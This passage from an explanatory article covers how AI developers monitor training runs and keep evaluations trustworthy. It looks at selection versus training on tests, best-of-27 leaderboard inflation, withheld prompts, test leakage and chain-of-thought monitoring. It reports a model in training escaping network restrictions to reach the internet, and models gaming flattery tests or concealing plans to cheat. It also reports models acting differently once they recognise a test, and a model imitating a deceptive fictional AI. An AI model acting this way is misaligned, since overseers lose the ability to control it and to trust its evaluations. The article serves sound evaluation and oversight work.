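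That calculation counts only wasted computation. A model that attacks outside systems during training does damage that a rerun can't undo, so the developer needs to find out before the next gate. OpenAI therefore monitors tool use continuously in reinforcement learning runs of its strongest models. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

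Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation for the model activity it covers. Monitoring the whole 100,000-hour run would take 20,000 GPU-hours, about three times as much as the six gates and the expected repeated training. That much computation makes sense for protecting other people's systems, but it would be a lot for catching flattery.

Even so, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions on September 20 and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Ziegler and colleagues wished for a similar way to stop a model in 2019, when GPT-2 spent a night learning to write explicit text.

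According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on October 1. By November 18, it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that these requirements slow its releases.

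### Choosing by a test or training on it

A developer can also use the results of a pre-release evaluation to change the model, and if it does this often enough, the results become a training signal. Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, one in ten of which produces an aligned model, meaning one that really behaves as the developer intends. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

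In the simplest procedure, the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and applies the test only at the end. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and tries another idea. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would pass too. The chance that a model is aligned, given that it has passed, is therefore

*90 / (90 + 90) = 50%*

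Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6, training runs on average to get one that passes. The test raises the chance that the developer's model is aligned from 10% to 50%, but requires discarding about 4.6 runs on average.

Suppose the developer adds the test score to the reward. A misaligned model may need only a small change to pass the test, and training will tend to produce that change. If the test counts how often the assistant criticizes an unsound business plan, the assistant may learn to mention one drawback and still call the plan brilliant. Nearly every model then passes, aligned or not, and the chance that a passing model is aligned may be no higher than the original 10%.

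Discarding a model that fails the test doesn't change any of the others. Some misaligned models still pass, by luck or because the test has gaps, but discarding the failures doesn't produce more of them, whereas training on the test does.

How much selection helps depends on how good the test and the ideas are. If 1% of ideas are good and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, passing raises a model's chance of being aligned from 1% to only about 2%. Several tests can work better than one. With two independent tests, each as good as the one in the earlier example, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned, but the developer needs about 11 runs to find such a model.

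The example also treats the ideas as unrelated, but most of them come from the same people working from the same theories. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether 19% of its ideas are good or only 1%, and considers both equally likely. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But after five failures, the 1% figure is more likely, and a sixth model that passes has only a 38% chance of being aligned. The more attempts a developer needs before a model passes, the less confident it should be that the model is aligned.

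There is also a case for training on the test. Whatever the developer does, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

*odds after passing = (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass) × odds before the test*

In the original procedure this is 9 × 1/9 = 1, or 50%. Training on the test may reduce the first factor to 1, which makes the test useless, but it may also increase the share of models that are aligned. If that share rises from 10% to 60%, the developer's model is more likely to be aligned than one chosen by selection, and it takes one run instead of 5.6. If the share rises to only 30%, selection would have been better.

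Which of these happens depends largely on timing. A weak model early in training may be able to pass only by behaving well, and the good behavior may persist as it becomes more capable. A strong model with settled habits is more likely to learn to pass without changing those habits. The developer's budget also matters, because a developer that can afford only one training run can't discard it. A developer that can afford a few may do best to use them to find out which training methods produce good models, then train the model it intends to release with the best method.

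Developers usually repair a failed model instead of discarding it, which falls between the two procedures. When Anthropic restored the missing dataset, it corrected a mistake it could identify without looking at a score, so later results remained fairly trustworthy. In the study by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 kept whichever dataset scored best.

### The best of 27 versions

Even if a developer uses test results only to choose among many versions of a model, the best score tends to overstate how good that version is. Suppose a developer trains 27 versions of its assistant, each of which responds to 20% of unsound plans with flattery. It tests each version on 400 such plans, so each measured rate has a standard error of two percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 27 rates will on average be about two standard errors too low, or 16%. The developer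 will then report an improvement, although all 27 versions flatter users at the same rate.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined a public case of this in the Chatbot Arena ranking. It found that a few companies could enter several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta entered 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The ranking therefore favored companies that could enter many versions, even if their models were no better.

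Testing on new prompts corrects for lucky scores, because the chosen version is no more likely than any other to be lucky again, but it doesn't correct for bias in the judges. If visitors to the site enjoy flattery, choosing the highest of 27 scores will tend to pick a flattering version, and new votes from the same visitors will confirm the choice, much as OpenAI's user trial did with GPT-4o.

### Prompts that the developers never see

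A developer can preserve an independent measure by splitting its test in two. Engineers read the responses to 400 prompts and use them to repair the model, while another team withholds 400 more and reports only the result. If the repaired model flatters users on 8% of the prompts the engineers saw and 15% of the withheld ones, the gap is about three standard errors, so the repair has probably fitted the prompts they saw more than it has fixed the underlying fault. Meta's rule after version 12, that a large gap between two win rates is a warning, follows the same principle.

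According to Google's reports on the Gemini models, the development team runs its own tests during training, and a group outside that team runs separate "assurance" evaluations. The outside group withholds its prompts and gives the developers only general findings, to keep them from fitting the model to the test.

Withholding the test prompts slows repair, because an engineer who learns only that the model failed has to guess which prompts it failed on. The withheld test is therefore better suited to checking a repair than to guiding one. Even when engineers see only the results, the test gradually becomes less useful, because each result helps them choose versions that suit the withheld prompts. The team should therefore replace the prompts from time to time. At ten minutes per prompt, writing 400 new ones takes about 67 hours, which is little compared with labeling a training set.

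A test can also leak into training by accident. In testing, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved like a fictional, deceptive AI from one of the company's own experiments. About 150,000 public transcripts from that research had ended up in the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. Anthropic removed most of the behavior by training the model on the experiment's prompts, paired with responses modeled on those of an older Claude. But the company could no longer rely on tests related to that research. It also began marking its published transcripts so that developers can exclude them from future training data.

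Some evidence is worth keeping out of the reward. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, and people can often see in these steps that a model plans to cheat. If graders penalize such plans, the model may learn to cheat without writing them down. In its September guidelines, OpenAI therefore says that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, The Indian Express reports. Monitors can still read it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misalignment across the steps of a run, investigates their causes, and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify training. This is closer to selection than to training on the measure, but the difference will gradually disappear if a developer adjusts the run every time the number of such signs rises.

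Withholding the prompts doesn't protect a test if the model recognizes tests in general. The guidelines call for developers to track this recognition and set thresholds that would block a run. Models that recognize tests can also look worse in them than in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the evaluation itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the tests could still be used to compare versions, even if the rates they gave were wrong.

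Outsiders can also have tests that the developer has never seen. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will receive training checkpoints and other internal material as their work requires. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. Among other claims, the team will examine whether training avoided giving the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, which is hard to check from finished responses alone. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.
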